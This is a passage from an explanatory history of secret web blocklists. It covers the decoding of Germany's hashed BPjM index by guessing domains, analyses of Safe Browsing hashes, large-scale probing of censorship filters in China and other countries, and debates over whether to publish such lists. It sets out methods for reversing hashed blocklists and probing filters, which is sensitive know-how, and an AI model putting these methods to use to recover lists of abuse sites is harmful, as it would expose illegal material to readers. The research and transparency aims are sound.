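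By 2013 several large providers were instead blocking a list from Interpol, the international police organisation, which covered only the worst child abuse sites. Delimiter's *AFP FOI review keeps filter info secret* (2013) reports that the scheme was nominally voluntary, but the federal police were believed to have issued notices under an existing telecommunications law asking providers to help. Delimiter's *Conroy misleads public on Internet filter* says the Interpol list probably contained fewer than a thousand sites, whereas Conroy had once speculated that the mandatory filter could handle 50,000. The narrower list removed most of the grounds for complaint about poker sites and photographers, but it was still given to providers without being made public.

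## 2014: Germany's hashed index is decoded by guessing

The Australian list probably came from a filter program that contained both the encrypted list and the means of decrypting it. Germany's youth protection agency gave filter makers a file containing only hashes, which have no decryption key. In July 2014 an anonymous programmer published nearly all of the German list after guessing the entries.

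### Two public lists and two secret ones

The agency was the Federal Department for Media Harmful to Young Persons (BPjM, from its German initials). It kept an index of media that could harm the development of children and teenagers, for example by inciting violence or racial hatred. A panel of twelve normally decided what went on the index. The family ministry appointed the chair, associations and other social groups named eight members, and state governments named three. A panel of three could decide obvious cases.

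The law divides the index into four parts, which Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe as follows.

| Part | What it lists | Who may have the material | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Books, discs and other physical media | Adults, but nobody may advertise it or let minors have it | Yes |
| B | Physical media that the BPjM considers criminal | Nobody may distribute it, even to adults | Yes |
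| C | Websites and other online media | Adults, behind an age check | No |
| D | Mostly online media that the BPjM considers criminal | Nobody may distribute it, even to adults | No |

If a court disagrees with the BPjM's opinion that an item is criminal, the item moves from B to A, or from D to A or C.

The BPjM printed the public parts of the index in its quarterly magazine, which any large German library stocked. According to Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites*, those parts listed about 3,000 films, 900 printed works, 400 games and 400 recordings. But the magazine carried a notice forbidding readers to pass it on to anyone under 18 (BPjM, 2014).

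Parts C and D were secret so that nobody could use them to find the material, much as Conroy had argued for keeping Australia's list secret. This is a reason to keep part D's addresses from everyone. It is a weaker reason for part C, because adults may lawfully see that material behind an age check and the only danger is that minors will use the list.

### The Cologne ruling

On 4 July 2013, a year before the decoding, the administrative court in Cologne rejected a request under Germany's freedom of information law for the secret parts of the index. The law gives anyone access to federal records without their giving a reason, but it makes an exception if disclosure could endanger public safety. German lawyers count the integrity of the legal order as part of public safety, and they require the danger to be concrete rather than abstract.

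The court found that handing over parts C and D would pose a concrete danger because it would break the youth protection law, which keeps those parts non-public. Any breach of the law, the court reasoned, damages the legal order. This reasoning required no evidence of what readers would do with the addresses, and it would also apply to a list of dead links if the law made that list secret.

The court's second ground did concern harm. Releasing the addresses would endanger the law's aim of protecting young people, whoever had asked for them.

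In September 2014 the same Cologne court upheld a private collector's right to a copy of an indexed pornographic video that was no longer on sale, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The BPjM had refused him a copy, partly because it did not own the distribution rights. After the ruling, an adult could get indexed material from the BPjM itself, but still not the addresses of indexed websites.

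### A copy in the router

Authorities can fine a German website operator up to €500,000 for breaking the rules on indexed material, but they have little power over operators abroad. The law therefore lets the BPjM pass foreign addresses from parts C and D to the industry's self-regulation bodies for use in opt-in filters. The BPjM and one of these bodies produced a file for this purpose, the BPjM-Modul, which went out monthly to software and hardware companies, including makers of home routers.

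When someone behind a filtering router tried to open a site, the router hashed the address and looked for the result in the file. The router's owner could test a link by clicking on it. The members of parliament wanted roughly this in 2021, when they asked for access to the secret parts to check the links on their own websites.

Routers store the file and check addresses against it themselves, so an owner can also copy the file to an ordinary computer and test addresses there. The BPjM cannot see how many addresses the owner tries.

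### Guessing every domain in half a minute

Suppose a chess federation lends its players tablets that block 3,000 websites offering computer analysis. The tablets store a hash of each domain, and one player copies the file. The player can't reverse a hash but can hash a guess, such as `chess-help.example`, and look for the result in the file.

Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015), in *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing*, give the number of registered domains in 2013 as 271 million. If the player's computer calculates ten million hashes a second, an assumed round figure, trying them all takes

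271,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 27 seconds.

The player needs only one pass, because the computer can compare each result with all 3,000 entries at once.

Collecting the domains is the slow part, because no public catalogue lists them all. Gerbet and colleagues used a public collection of about 107 million, roughly two-fifths of the total. Someone decoding the index could add names from link directories, search results and other blocklists.

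Page addresses are far more numerous. Google said in 2013 that it knew of 60 trillion. Hashing them all at the same speed would take 69 days, which is feasible, but anyone trying this would first need Google's list of addresses.

Kyle Drake, whose company hosted the decoded German list, told Motherboard that the possible inputs were "just a list of every web site in existence". He also blamed the BPjM's choice of hash function, MD5, which he said "has been broken for years". MD5 is broken in the sense that cryptographers can make two different texts with the same hash, but that does not help anyone recover an unknown domain. The player in the example could guess just as well against SHA-256, a newer function without this flaw.

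### Salts, slow hashes and secret keys

The chess federation could make guessing harder in several ways, but the tablet still has to check addresses without contacting a server, so everything it needs for the check must be on the tablet, where the player can copy it.

A salt is a random string that the federation adds to each domain before hashing it. Using one salt for the whole list stops the player from looking up the hashes in a table that someone else has already made. But the tablet must store the salt, so the player can read it and guess the domains, which still takes 27 seconds.

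A different salt for each entry is better because the player must then hash every domain 3,000 times, once with each salt, which takes about 22 and a half hours. The tablet must also calculate 3,000 hashes for every site a user visits, but even at a tenth of the player's speed this takes only three thousandths of a second. The federation can therefore use separate salts with little extra computation, but they delay a patient player by only about a day. Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?* likewise notes, about a different attack on hashed blocklists, that using many public salts only multiplies the attacker's work by the number of salts.

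A slow hash is a function designed to take a lot of computation. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, a person guessing needs about 314 days to try all 271 million domains on one computer, or a little over three days on a hundred. But they can start with the most likely domains, and trying 100,000, about as many as Nikki had tested in Finland, would take one computer less than three hours. The tablet's users would also wait an extra tenth of a second for each new domain. Many web pages load material from dozens of domains, so the delay could add up to several seconds. A cheap home router would probably be even slower, while the person guessing could use a much faster machine.

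Combining the two methods would defeat the purpose of the tablet. With 3,000 separate salts and a hash that takes a tenth of a second, the tablet would need five minutes to check one domain.

A key would stop guessing completely if it stayed secret. The federation would mix the key into every hash, so a player without it could not calculate the hash of any candidate. But an offline tablet would have to store the key, so someone who takes the software apart could find it, as with Cyber Patrol. The federation could keep the key on a server instead, but then the tablet would have to query the server about addresses. Later cryptographic designs rely on this kind of help from a server.

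Better hashing could have lengthened the decoding from half a minute to days or months. Such a delay matters for a list that changes quickly, but it would have helped the German index less because many of its entries stayed the same for years.

### Two evenings and several months

The person who decoded the index told Netzpolitik, a German digital rights news site, that they came across the hashed file by chance and treated it as a puzzle (*Interview with BPjM-Leaker*). They tried the names of sites they expected to be on the list until they understood how the BPjM had calculated the hashes. Extracting the file and working out the scheme took two evenings.

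The file hashed the site and the path (the part of an address after the slash) separately. This made entries for individual pages easier to decode, because someone who had identified the site then had to guess only the path, and could look at the site's pages for ideas. With a single hash for the whole address, they would have had to guess both correctly at once.

The decoder then spent several months collecting lists of domains to test, though they said it "wasn't that many hours" in total. They thought first-year computer science homework was usually harder and could not believe that nobody had done it before. Somebody may have done it earlier, since anyone who decoded the file for private use would have had no reason to announce it.

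The published list had about 3,000 entries. Motherboard gives both "nearly 3,000" and around 3,700, without explaining the difference. Gerbet and colleagues put the share of entries recovered at 99%, far more than the roughly one quarter of the Finnish list that Nikki recovered.

The decoder considered keeping the result private, sending it to WikiLeaks or writing about it under their own name. They instead published the list anonymously, with the raw data and an explanation so that others could check it. They argued that the BPjM had already published the list and that they had only transformed the data. This is true in the narrow sense that the BPjM had published the hashes, but decoding them made the list usable by people who could not or would not do the guessing themselves.

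### Dead sites and stray slashes

In notes quoted by Techdirt, the decoder wrote that "questionable content" was still accessible on only 50–60% of the domains. About 10% were not registered, another 10% were parked with only a placeholder page, and about 20% had no content of their own.

The decoder probably did not confirm what was on those remaining sites. They told Netzpolitik that they tried to visit and categorise every entry but soon gave up because 3,000 websites were too many. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of entries that still served their purpose. It is also fairly good evidence that the list was neglected, since checking whether a domain exists is easy to automate. AK Zensur had found the Danish police list in a similar state.

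Some entries had never worked. In several cases the BPjM had added a slash to the end of a file's address, which changed the hash, so the filter let the real page through. In another case, the BPjM seems to have wanted to block every subdomain of a joke website that repeated whatever name a visitor typed. It entered the German words for "any name" as if they were a wildcard, so it blocked only the subdomain with that exact name.

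A person reading a plain list might have noticed the extra slashes, but filter makers received only hashes, and the hash of a mistyped address looks like any other hash. Hashing hid the addresses from the companies best placed to test them, yet the decoder still recovered them.

The index also blocked harmless material. One entry covered the complete sales list of Discogs, a music database and marketplace, probably because someone had once offered a banned album there. Another entry was a domain that had stopped hosting pornography at least three years earlier and now belonged to a start-up with an iPhone photo app. Search companies dropped addresses on the index, so the start-up could not appear in German search results. For some YouTube accounts, the BPjM had listed the account page but not the offending videos, so the filter blocked the harmless page and let the videos through.

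Owners who knew about a listing had some remedies, although Drake complained that there was apparently no legal way to challenge the list. BPjM's *Jahresrückblick 2015* (2016), its review of the year, reports that it removed one website from the list at the operator's request, after the operator had deleted links to harmful material. It also removed a music video after a higher court suspended the listing. But an owner who did not know about a listing had no reason to apply for removal, and the start-up might have blamed its absence from Google on something else. The review also describes other online listings and the reasons for them, so the BPjM did not treat every entry as too dangerous to discuss.

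### The attempt to remove the list

Netzpolitik reported the decoding and linked to the list. The Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), an expert body that works for Germany's state media regulators, then threatened the site with a criminal complaint for making child pornography available. Netzpolitik removed the link the day after its report, so the threat led to no court ruling on whether linking to such a list was a crime.

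The KJM also emailed Neocities, the free web host that carried the list. Netzpolitik's *BPjM-Leak* quotes the email, in which the KJM said that the list contained child abuse material, animal pornography and Nazi propaganda, among other things, and that "All of the URLs are illegal under German law". Netzpolitik asked the KJM which laws the URLs broke.

The KJM's sentence was misleading at best. The module combined parts C and D, and adults may see part C material behind an age check. An ordinary pornography site without such a check does break German rules, so the KJM may have been technically right. But the email described that site in the same words as one showing child abuse, and its argument for having an American company remove the list was that child abuse material is also illegal in the United States.

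The decoder told Netzpolitik that they knew of no domain on the list with child abuse material. This is weak evidence that there was none, since they had visited few of the sites, and the German government later confirmed that some of the addresses led to criminal content. The decoder said that if they learned of such a domain, they would report it to the host and the registrar and replace the address with its hash. Anyone willing to repeat the guessing could still have recovered the address, though a casual reader would no longer have seen it.

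Drake called the publication a "responsible and justified disclosure". Lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, advised him informally but could not tell him whether hosting the readable list was legal. Following the decoder's own suggestion, Drake asked for the addresses to be taken down until he knew more. The decoder agreed, and the explanation of how the hashing had failed stayed online.

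Drake also feared that the BPjM would put Neocities on the index. If it listed the whole domain, the filters would block more than 22,700 websites because of one. He thought it abusive to use a secret list to suppress discussion of that list, as the Finnish police had arguably done with Nikki's website. Motherboard notes, however, that the KJM's letter was polite and contained no explicit legal threat.

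By the time Drake spoke to Motherboard, other people had copied the list to many websites, so removing the addresses from Neocities did little to stop a determined reader. Techdirt argued that the KJM had only drawn more attention to the list. This is plausible, but Techdirt gave no figures for how many people read it before or after the threats.

### The module stays in use

The KJM had made the threats, but the BPjM was responsible for the module and kept it in use. In its review of 2015, the BPjM wrote that the federal police were referring child abuse material to it for inclusion in the module, but did not mention the decoding or any change in the file's format.

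These referrals resumed in March 2015, after the pause that followed the decoding, but a later description suggests that the problem had not been fixed. BoxMatrix's *BPJM*, a page in a wiki about home routers, still describes the module as MD5 hashes of addresses and domains. The page uses the name that the department took after a 2021 reform, the Federal Agency for Child and Youth Protection in the Media, so somebody has edited it since then. This is only modest evidence that the format stayed the same, because a wiki can repeat old technical details under a new name. In the preface to the German government's *Indizierungspraxis der Bundeszentrale für Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz* (2026), the members of parliament who asked the questions describe the agency as the central federal regulator in this field.

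Companies also still sell products that include the module. In a manual page titled *BPjM module*, the German router maker LANCOM Systems recommends it for schools and promises automatic updates. The manual says customers cannot make exceptions, so a school that finds a harmless site on the list cannot unblock it within the module.

### Google's and Yandex's shortened hashes

Gerbet and colleagues presented a much larger test of guessing at a conference in Toulouse in 2016. They were mainly worried about the privacy of people browsing the web. They studied Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns users of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and other browsers about sites that carry malware or try to steal passwords. They also studied a service from the Russian search company Yandex, which copied Google's design and added more lists, including one of pornography sites.

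In the version they studied, the browser stores only the first 32 bits of each 256-bit hash. When a user opens a page, the browser hashes the address and several shortened forms of it, such as the domain alone. If none of the results begins with a stored value, the page is not on the list. If one does, the browser sends those 32 bits to Google, which replies with every full hash that starts with them. The browser then checks whether the full hash it computed is among them.

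Google shortens the hashes to save space and to make it harder for itself to tell what someone is reading, not to keep the list secret. As Educated Guesswork explains, if the browser sent full hashes, Google could identify most of the pages by hashing addresses it already knew. The German decoder used the same method, but here it would reveal the user's browsing instead of the list.

Gerbet and colleagues collected the shortened hashes and tested them against several candidate sets. The largest set, the collection of 107 million domains, matched 20% of Google's malware list, 31% of Yandex's, and 55.7% of the 99,990 entries on Yandex's main pornography list. It matched only 2.5% of Google's phishing list, which covers sites that impersonate banks and other services to steal passwords.

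Some of these matches must be accidents. There are about 4.29 billion possible 32-bit values, so the chance that at least one of 107 million unrelated domains matches a given entry is roughly

107,000,000 ÷ 4,290,000,000 ≈ 2.5%.

This is the same as the share found for the phishing list, so the collection may not have identified any real phishing domains. The researchers blamed the low figure on the collection's age, since phishing domains are often short-lived. Correcting for accidental matches also lowers the result for Google's malware list, to about 17 or 18%, but makes little difference to the figure for pornography.

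A far smaller, well-chosen set of candidates did better on phishing than a hundred million names from a general catalogue. It contained 151,331 addresses that other sources had already reported as phishing, and these matched 11,155 entries, or 3.5% of Google's list. Chance would account for about 11 of those matches.

They concluded that recovering such lists would take a large capacity to crawl the web, which ordinary users do not have. The German decoder had managed without it because the index was small and changed slowly, and most of its sites were easy to find. Google, by contrast, was detecting more than 9,500 new malicious websites a day in 2012. By the time an outsider had collected candidates for such a list, many of the entries would have changed.

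The researchers also found shortened hashes with no full hash behind them. Google's two main lists had 159 in total, and Yandex's phishing list had 31,325 among its 31,593 entries. These might have come from an update error or delay, from tampering, or from the companies adding decoys to mislead anyone trying to reconstruct the list. Decoys would barely affect a browser, because the server would report no real match. But a tester with only the shortened hashes could not tell a decoy from a site that nobody had guessed yet.

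## 2017–2026: Researchers rebuild national blocklists by bulk testing

The person who decoded Germany's index had a copy of the file and could test guesses against it. National filters mostly run on equipment inside providers' networks, so outsiders have no file and must probe the filter itself. Clayton tried this on 256 addresses in 2005. By 2023 researchers had tested about a billion domains against China's filter, and in 2026 a group in Potsdam compiled lists of blocked domains for 190 countries.

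### Telling a block from an ordinary failure

A bulk test needs a candidate set and a way to send requests through the filter. The main difficulty is that requests also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 of a million candidate domains, and 1% of requests to the others fail by chance. One round of testing then turns up the 1,000 blocked domains and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the tester counts only domains that fail three times in a row, and the chance failures are independent, the expected number of mistakes drops to

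999,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 1.

Repeating the test does not help with sites that fail every time. Some no longer exist, and the tester can rule these out by trying them from a country with little censorship. But others turn away visitors from particular countries, so they work from abroad and fail inside the country being tested, just as blocked sites do.

Researchers can test whether a filter blocks a domain without contacting the site itself. Many filters inspect the domain name in a request and react to it wherever the request is going. A tester can therefore send a request that names the domain to an unrelated machine on the other side of the filter. The real site never receives the request, so it cannot cause any interference.

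The tester then tries to infer the rule behind the results. If a domain and all its known subdomains fail, the filter probably has one entry for the whole domain, and the tester can confirm this by trying a few invented subdomains.

### Choosing candidates by meaning

In 2007 Jedidiah Crandall and colleagues introduced ConceptDoppler, a system for finding the keywords that China's filter blocked in web traffic. It used statistics about which words occur in similar texts to find words related to sensitive topics, so the researchers could first test those most likely to be blocked. They found 122 blocked keywords. Others later used the same idea to find blocked websites and, more recently, to test chatbots.

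*FilteredWeb* (Darer, Farnan and Wright, 2017) used a search engine to find sites that China might be blocking. The program downloaded some pages that China blocked, picked the five words that best distinguished each page from ordinary text, and searched for them on Bing. It then tested the sites in the results and repeated the process with any that were blocked.

To test a domain, the program sent DNS queries about it to eight Chinese IP addresses where no DNS server was running. Any reply therefore had to come from the filter, which sends false answers to queries about blocked domains. By February 2017 the program had found 1,355 blocked domains, 30 times as many as were on the most widely used public list. Of these, 759 were outside the world's 1,000 most popular sites.

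The program searched only for words in the Latin alphabet, so it was poorly suited to finding sites written in Chinese. Darer (2020), in *Monitoring Internet Censorship; Linguistic Connectivity within the Webgraph*, also looked for candidates by following links from blocked pages, and extended the testing to Indonesia, Iran and Turkey.

*Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (Tang, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) started from 139,957 addresses on existing lists, including WikiLeaks' copies of the Danish, Norwegian, Finnish and Australian blocklists, along with three from Thailand. Only 51,313 still led to a working page with enough text to analyse. The software identified each page's topics, used language models and Google Trends to suggest related ones, and searched the web for all of them. This produced 119,255 addresses on 35,147 domains, most of which were not on the original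 lists.

They tested these addresses from 11 locations up to 50 times each between November 2023 and March 2024, and compared the results with a baseline from five places with little censorship. They also checked their findings with software from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a project whose volunteers test websites from their own connections. They found over 1,400 suspected blocked domains that were not on the original lists. More than 1,000 of these were inaccessible from China.

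### Testing every domain in the catalogue

GFWatch, which Nguyen Phong Hoang and colleagues presented in 2021, took its candidates mainly from registries' files of registered domains instead of guessing which domains might be blocked. Over nine months it tested an average of 411 million domains a day and found 311,000 that China's DNS filter blocked. Like FilteredWeb, it sent its queries to machines that could not answer them, so a reply was evidence that the filter had intervened.

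China filters web traffic as well as DNS. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes a successor, GFWeb, which tested the filters for unencrypted (HTTP) and encrypted (HTTPS) web traffic. Between February 2022 and September 2023 it tested 1.02 billion domain names, including subdomains. The HTTP filter blocked 943,000 registered domains and the HTTPS filter 55,000.

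GFWeb sent test traffic between machines that the researchers controlled on both sides of the filter. When the filter detected a forbidden name, it sent both machines forged messages to end the connection. The researchers could record these messages at either end, and they retested the base domain of each name that triggered them.

They also had to allow for the filter's interference with later traffic between the same two machines. Sometimes it kept sending forged messages, which could make the next, harmless domain look blocked. At other times it silently dropped the traffic for up to 350 seconds, so a blocked domain tested during that time would produce no forged message and might look open. Repeating a test too soon could repeat the error, so the calculation above holds only if testers wait long enough between attempts or vary the connection.

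### Inferring the rules

Testers can see which domains a filter blocks, but they have to work out which blocklist entries are responsible. While developing GFWatch, the researchers found that China's DNS filter was blocking every name that ended in `torproject.org`, the domain of the anonymity network Tor. The rule did not require a dot before the name, so it also blocked `mentorproject.org` and `ventilatorproject.org`. Rules this broad made more than 41,000 unrelated sites inaccessible in China. By the time of GFWeb, the filter no longer overblocked in this way.

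Someone with the actual list would have seen a single badly written entry for Tor, but researchers probing the blocklist saw blocked sites with no common subject and had to notice that their names shared an ending. Probing also didn't reveal why an entry had been added or which official had added it.

China seems to have more than one blocklist. In an average month the researchers found 528,000 domains blocked by the HTTP filter, 247,000 by the DNS filter and 24,000 by the HTTPS filter. Hoang and Feamster suggest that the HTTPS list is shorter because inspecting encrypted connections takes more resources. About 1,000 domains triggered the HTTPS filter only when tested from inside China, so a tester abroad would have missed them.

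Testers could also mistake blocking by hosting companies for government censorship. In China, Aliyun redirected requests for 7.8 million registered domains, and QCloud did so for 6.8 million, because the sites had no Chinese licence. Each total is several times the number that the national HTTP filter blocked. A careless tester could have wrongly added millions of domains to a reconstructed government blocklist, including `example.com`, which exists only for use in examples.

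China Telecom, a state-owned provider, redirected requests for 478,000 domain names to a page urging users to install an anti-fraud app. The names included that of Baidu, the country's main search engine, and each was redirected only for a short time. Hoang and Feamster suspect that the provider chose which requests to redirect more or less at random. If so, the 478,000 names did not come from a blocklist.

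GFWeb's candidate set was enormous, but it consisted of domain names. The HTTP filter can also block individual pages that contain particular keywords, and even a complete list of domains would not reveal this blocking.

### Lists for 190 countries

In 2026 Riedler, Ververis and Bajpai tried to cover the whole world in *The WorldWideBlock Toolkit* by combining OONI's volunteer data with their own tests. They began with about 20.5 million volunteer results from September 2024 to February 2025. An anomaly in this data does not show what caused it, since parental controls or an office firewall can also stop a page from loading. France and Brazil were among the three countries with the most anomalies in the raw counts.

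The researchers therefore sent about 486 million requests to servers on the volunteers' networks, naming domains the volunteers had tested. They generally counted a domain as blocked only if they got a recognisable government or provider block page, or if the volunteer's test and their own both pointed to interference on the same network. DNS blocks were harder to check because only 1,112 of the 32,217 DNS servers the volunteers had used were reachable from outside. For the rest, the researchers had to rely on answers OONI had already recorded.

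After these checks, Iran, Russia and China had the most blocked domains, and France fell to thirteenth. But the United States was still in the top ten, which the researchers attributed to remaining false positives. They compiled lists for 190 countries but reported blocking in only 163, so a list for a country is not evidence of censorship there.

They judged their results partly by comparing them with Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. This is a sensible check for large errors, but free countries can block many sites too. Poland's official lists contain about 50,000 gambling domains and 365,000 phishing domains, so a method that ranked Poland first for blocking would not necessarily be wrong.

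Riedler and colleagues found 40 such official lists, from 26 mostly European countries. The lists show how much probing misses. OONI's volunteers had tested about 136,000 different domains worldwide, less than a third of the number of entries on Poland's lists. The researchers acknowledge that their lists are incomplete and say OONI needs to test more widely.

The tests also detected one country's blocks in another. Requests to servers in Kyrgyzstan returned Russia's national block page for 3,695 domains, probably because some of Kyrgyzstan's traffic passes through Russia. People in Kyrgyzstan may therefore be subject to parts of a blocklist that their own government did not write.

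Some governments let the public look up a domain without publishing the full list. Russia makes users solve a puzzle for each query, which slows bulk testing. Kazakhstan's service returned every entry that matched a very short query, so the researchers were able to get the entire blocklist, including the dates of the blocks.

### The German copyright blocks

In Germany, students have used both a leak and probing to track the blocks of the CUII, the private body of copyright holders and internet providers. For several years these blocks were easy to recognise because providers' DNS servers directed customers who looked up a blocked domain to a CUII notice page. TorrentFreak (2023), a news site about copyright and file sharing, reported that the provider 1&1 had briefly sent readers of the technology site heise online to this page by mistake.

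A website that collected reports of blocked domains opened in 2021 and closed in 2023. *Exposing the CUII* (Lina, 2024) describes how Lina, then a 17-year-old student, took over the site's address and wrote software to query the providers about each domain. A friend then obtained the CUII's own list, which gave the software 284 domains and subdomains to check.

By August 2024, the students had found outdated blocks on 41 of 122 separate domains. According to TorrentFreak's *Homebrew Transparency Portal Reveals Needlessly Blocked ‘Pirate’ Sites*, some of these domains had expired, some were for sale and others redirected to lawful content. The CUII's code of conduct required copyright holders to watch for such changes, and the CUII's chairman agreed that domains without infringing material should be unblocked. The CUII said it had already told providers to lift several blocks, so the providers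 may have caused some of the delay.

The CUII told heise online that publishing its list would encourage commercial crime and help the owners of blocked sites get round the blocks. The second concern is weak, because owners can detect a block by trying to open their site from a German connection. heise online also asked the Federal Network Agency, which regulates net neutrality, about the blocked sites, and was referred to the students' website.

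The blocks became harder to recognise in February 2025, when Telefónica, the last of the four large providers to point blocked domains to the notice page, began answering as if those domains did not exist. Lina (2025) writes in *A German ISP tampered with their DNS* that Telekom, Vodafone and 1&1 had made the same change some months earlier. Telefónica made the change on a Friday, two hours after someone on its network used the students' website to look up a domain that appeared to belong to Telefónica itself. Telefónica's DNS server was reporting that domain as blocked by the CUII.

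The change in the blocks is well documented. Lina's software recorded it as hundreds of domains apparently being unblocked at once, and heise online also reports such changes. Lina infers that Telefónica did this to sabotage the website and calls it tampering in the post's title, but writes of the motive, "We can only speculate." The visit came from the network of a provider with many customers, so it does not prove that an employee was responsible, though an ordinary customer had little reason to look up that domain. Telefónica might also have been copying the other three providers.

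Lina had the website working again by the end of the day, but the results were less certain. Providers block sites for other reasons, such as terrorist content, and without the notice page a tester can't tell which blocks come from the CUII. Lina now compares the results with a list of known blocks from other sources.

In July 2025 the CUII stopped deciding on new blocks itself and began coordinating only court-ordered ones, according to *Germany's private internet censorship organization gives up* (Lina, 2025). The old blocks remained. Lina attributes the change to the students' publicity and pressure from the Federal Network Agency. According to MediaWrites, a law firm's blog, European law allows courts to order such blocks if they are proportionate and do not unduly restrict lawful use of the internet. But the friend who obtained the list says that providers often fail to appear in court,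 so the judge rules without examining the case in depth, and the CUII's other members then follow the ruling voluntarily.

The students later lost access to the CUII's current list. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Clearingstelle Urheberrecht sperrt Domain wegen Rechtschreibfehler* that the copy a member had accidentally exposed is now offline. Netzpolitik had earlier named that member as the provider 1&1 Versatel. Lina and friends now scan for blocked domains instead, which is much closer to reconstructing the list from scratch.

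Schwarzbeck writes that they scan "the entire internet", which cannot be literally true, because nobody has a complete catalogue of domains. The scan found two blocked sites that no longer existed and one blocked domain that had never existed, apparently because the CUII left out a letter when it meant to block a sports streaming site. The students must have tested more than a catalogue of registered domains, since the misspelled name would not have been in one.

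### What a censorship company's files contained

In September 2025 a group of hacktivists published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge Networks and a related laboratory. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. It sells censorship systems in China and abroad, including to Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia. Geedge's files let researchers compare their candidate sets with the domains the company had collected.

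In *Geedge Cases* (2026), Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues searched the files, including text inside images and old versions of source code, for anything that looked like a domain. They found 14.4 million strings, many of which were things like software file names, and kept the 6.9 million that worked as domains.

The leak contained few explicit lists of what Geedge's equipment was set to block, because such lists were sensitive customer data. Many of the leaked domains came from collections that seem to record people's internet traffic. Others came from popularity rankings, lists of VPN servers and a file of adult sites. A domain's presence in the leak therefore meant only that it had been of some interest to Geedge or a customer. To find out which were blocked, Sheffey and colleagues tested each domain 25 times, from China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria.

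They ran the same tests on two standard candidate sets. One was Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular domains. The other came from Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group whose volunteers choose sites that censors are likely to block. The results from China were as follows:

| Candidate set | Domains tested | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen Lab, China list | 589 | 243 | 41.3% |
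| Citizen Lab, all lists | 37,919 | 2,696 | 7.1% |
| Tranco | 1,000,000 | 7,821 | 0.8% |
| Geedge files | 6,915,266 | 218,339 | 3.2% |

People with local knowledge made by far the most accurate guesses, but only a few hundred of them. The Geedge files yielded far more blocked domains, partly because they contained so many candidates and partly because those candidates were four times as likely to be blocked as the popular sites.

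Across the four countries, 298,955 of the blocked domains in the leak (93.7%) were on neither standard list. This is strong evidence that studies using only those two lists miss most of what national filters block. It does not show that GFWeb missed those domains too, because GFWeb drew on far larger catalogues, which Sheffey and colleagues acknowledge might overlap more with the leak.

The leak also had gaps. It contained about half of the Tranco domains that China blocked and only a quarter of the blocked domains from Citizen Lab's combined lists, so testers who relied on it alone would have missed many sites that volunteers already knew about.

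A few files more closely resembled a real configuration. One set described Geedge's equipment on a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou and listed sites to allow and block. The rules also covered fraudulent apps and the text that certain programs send with their requests to identify themselves. A researcher testing domain names one by one would not have found those rules.

### Who takes the risk

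Sending the test requests may be dangerous in some countries. OONI's volunteers use their own connections, so an internet provider may be able to see that a particular customer has tried to open forbidden sites. Tang and colleagues give this risk as one reason to choose candidates automatically and test from servers, so that volunteers don't have to look for sensitive pages themselves.

Remote tests move the risk to whoever owns the machine at the other end. GFWeb used the researchers' own machines. Riedler and colleagues used other people's servers, but chose ones that mainly belonged to internet providers and governments, because they thought these owners were unlikely to be harmed by the tests. That choice seems reasonable, although the owners did not volunteer.

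A person can also take part in such a test without knowing it. RIPE Atlas lets users send test requests through small devices that volunteers keep at home or at work. RIPE Atlas discourages requests to sites that could get a host into trouble. But when Riedler and colleagues compared six months of its measurements with their blocklists, they found that 17% of the measurements in Iran, and about 15% of those in Russia and in China, involved a domain that seemed to be blocked there. They propose using reconstructed blocklists to screen out such requests and protect the people who host the devices.

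### Whether to publish the results

Darer and colleagues concluded that it was ethical to publish details of systems that governments had deliberately kept closed, because the data helps political scientists and the public understand censorship. They also thought their method put nobody at risk, since it relied on a search engine instead of volunteers. An appendix to Darer's thesis lists discovered domains for all four countries. Sheffey and colleagues plan to release every domain they extracted from the leak, and argue that the public interest outweighs Geedge's rights over its files.

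Riedler and colleagues were more cautious, publishing the domains on official lists but withholding any others they found, to reduce the risk to people in censored countries. But this means the owner of a wrongly blocked site can't learn about the block from their work unless the government has already published the entry.

The case for publishing a blocklist is strongest when a government blocks news or political opposition. Most readers of the list are then people the government is trying to keep uninformed, and publishing is partly meant to help them find the sites. When the list covers child abuse material, publishing has no comparable benefit to offset the risk that readers will use the addresses.

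Large national lists are hard to sort into one kind or the other. One Geedge file of adult sites contained more than 24,000 domains that the tests showed were blocked. Checking the content of that many sites would take a lot of work, and opening some of them might be illegal. A researcher who publishes the full list may therefore include addresses of sites that nobody on the team has looked at.

Automatic searching makes this problem worse. FilteredWeb and the system that Tang and colleagues built both download blocked pages and look for similar ones. Given a working page of child abuse material, such software could find more of it. The old police lists that Tang and colleagues used probably posed little danger of this, since AK Zensur had found more than half of its Danish sample offline by 2010. A current list from a hotline such as the IWF would pose a greater danger because more of its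 pages would still be online.

Researchers can report a filter's mistakes without printing its harmful entries. Hoang and Feamster explained China's overblocking by naming Tor and two innocent sites that the rule against Tor also blocked. With an abuse list, a researcher could likewise publish the wrongly blocked sites and the error rate, and give the remaining addresses only to the police or a hotline.

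## 2019–2026: Lists that can be checked without being read

A secret key would have protected Germany's hashed index from guessing, but only if the key stayed off the devices that did the checking. Cryptographers avoid this problem by splitting the calculation between two computers. The user's device sends an item in masked form, a server applies the key, and the device learns only whether the item is on the list. Google has used this method since 2019 to warn people whose passwords have appeared in a data breach. In 2021 Apple planned to use a related method to find child abuse images, and a Swiss foundation now uses the original method to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

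### Three websites and a secret key

Suppose the chess federation blocks only three websites on its players' tablets. A public formula turns every domain into a number, and these three become 4, 9 and 13. The federation chooses a secret key, 3. It raises each number to the third power, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder:

4³ → 18, 9³ → 16, 13³ → 12.

It puts 18, 16 and 12 on every tablet. A player can copy them, but can't test a guess without the key.

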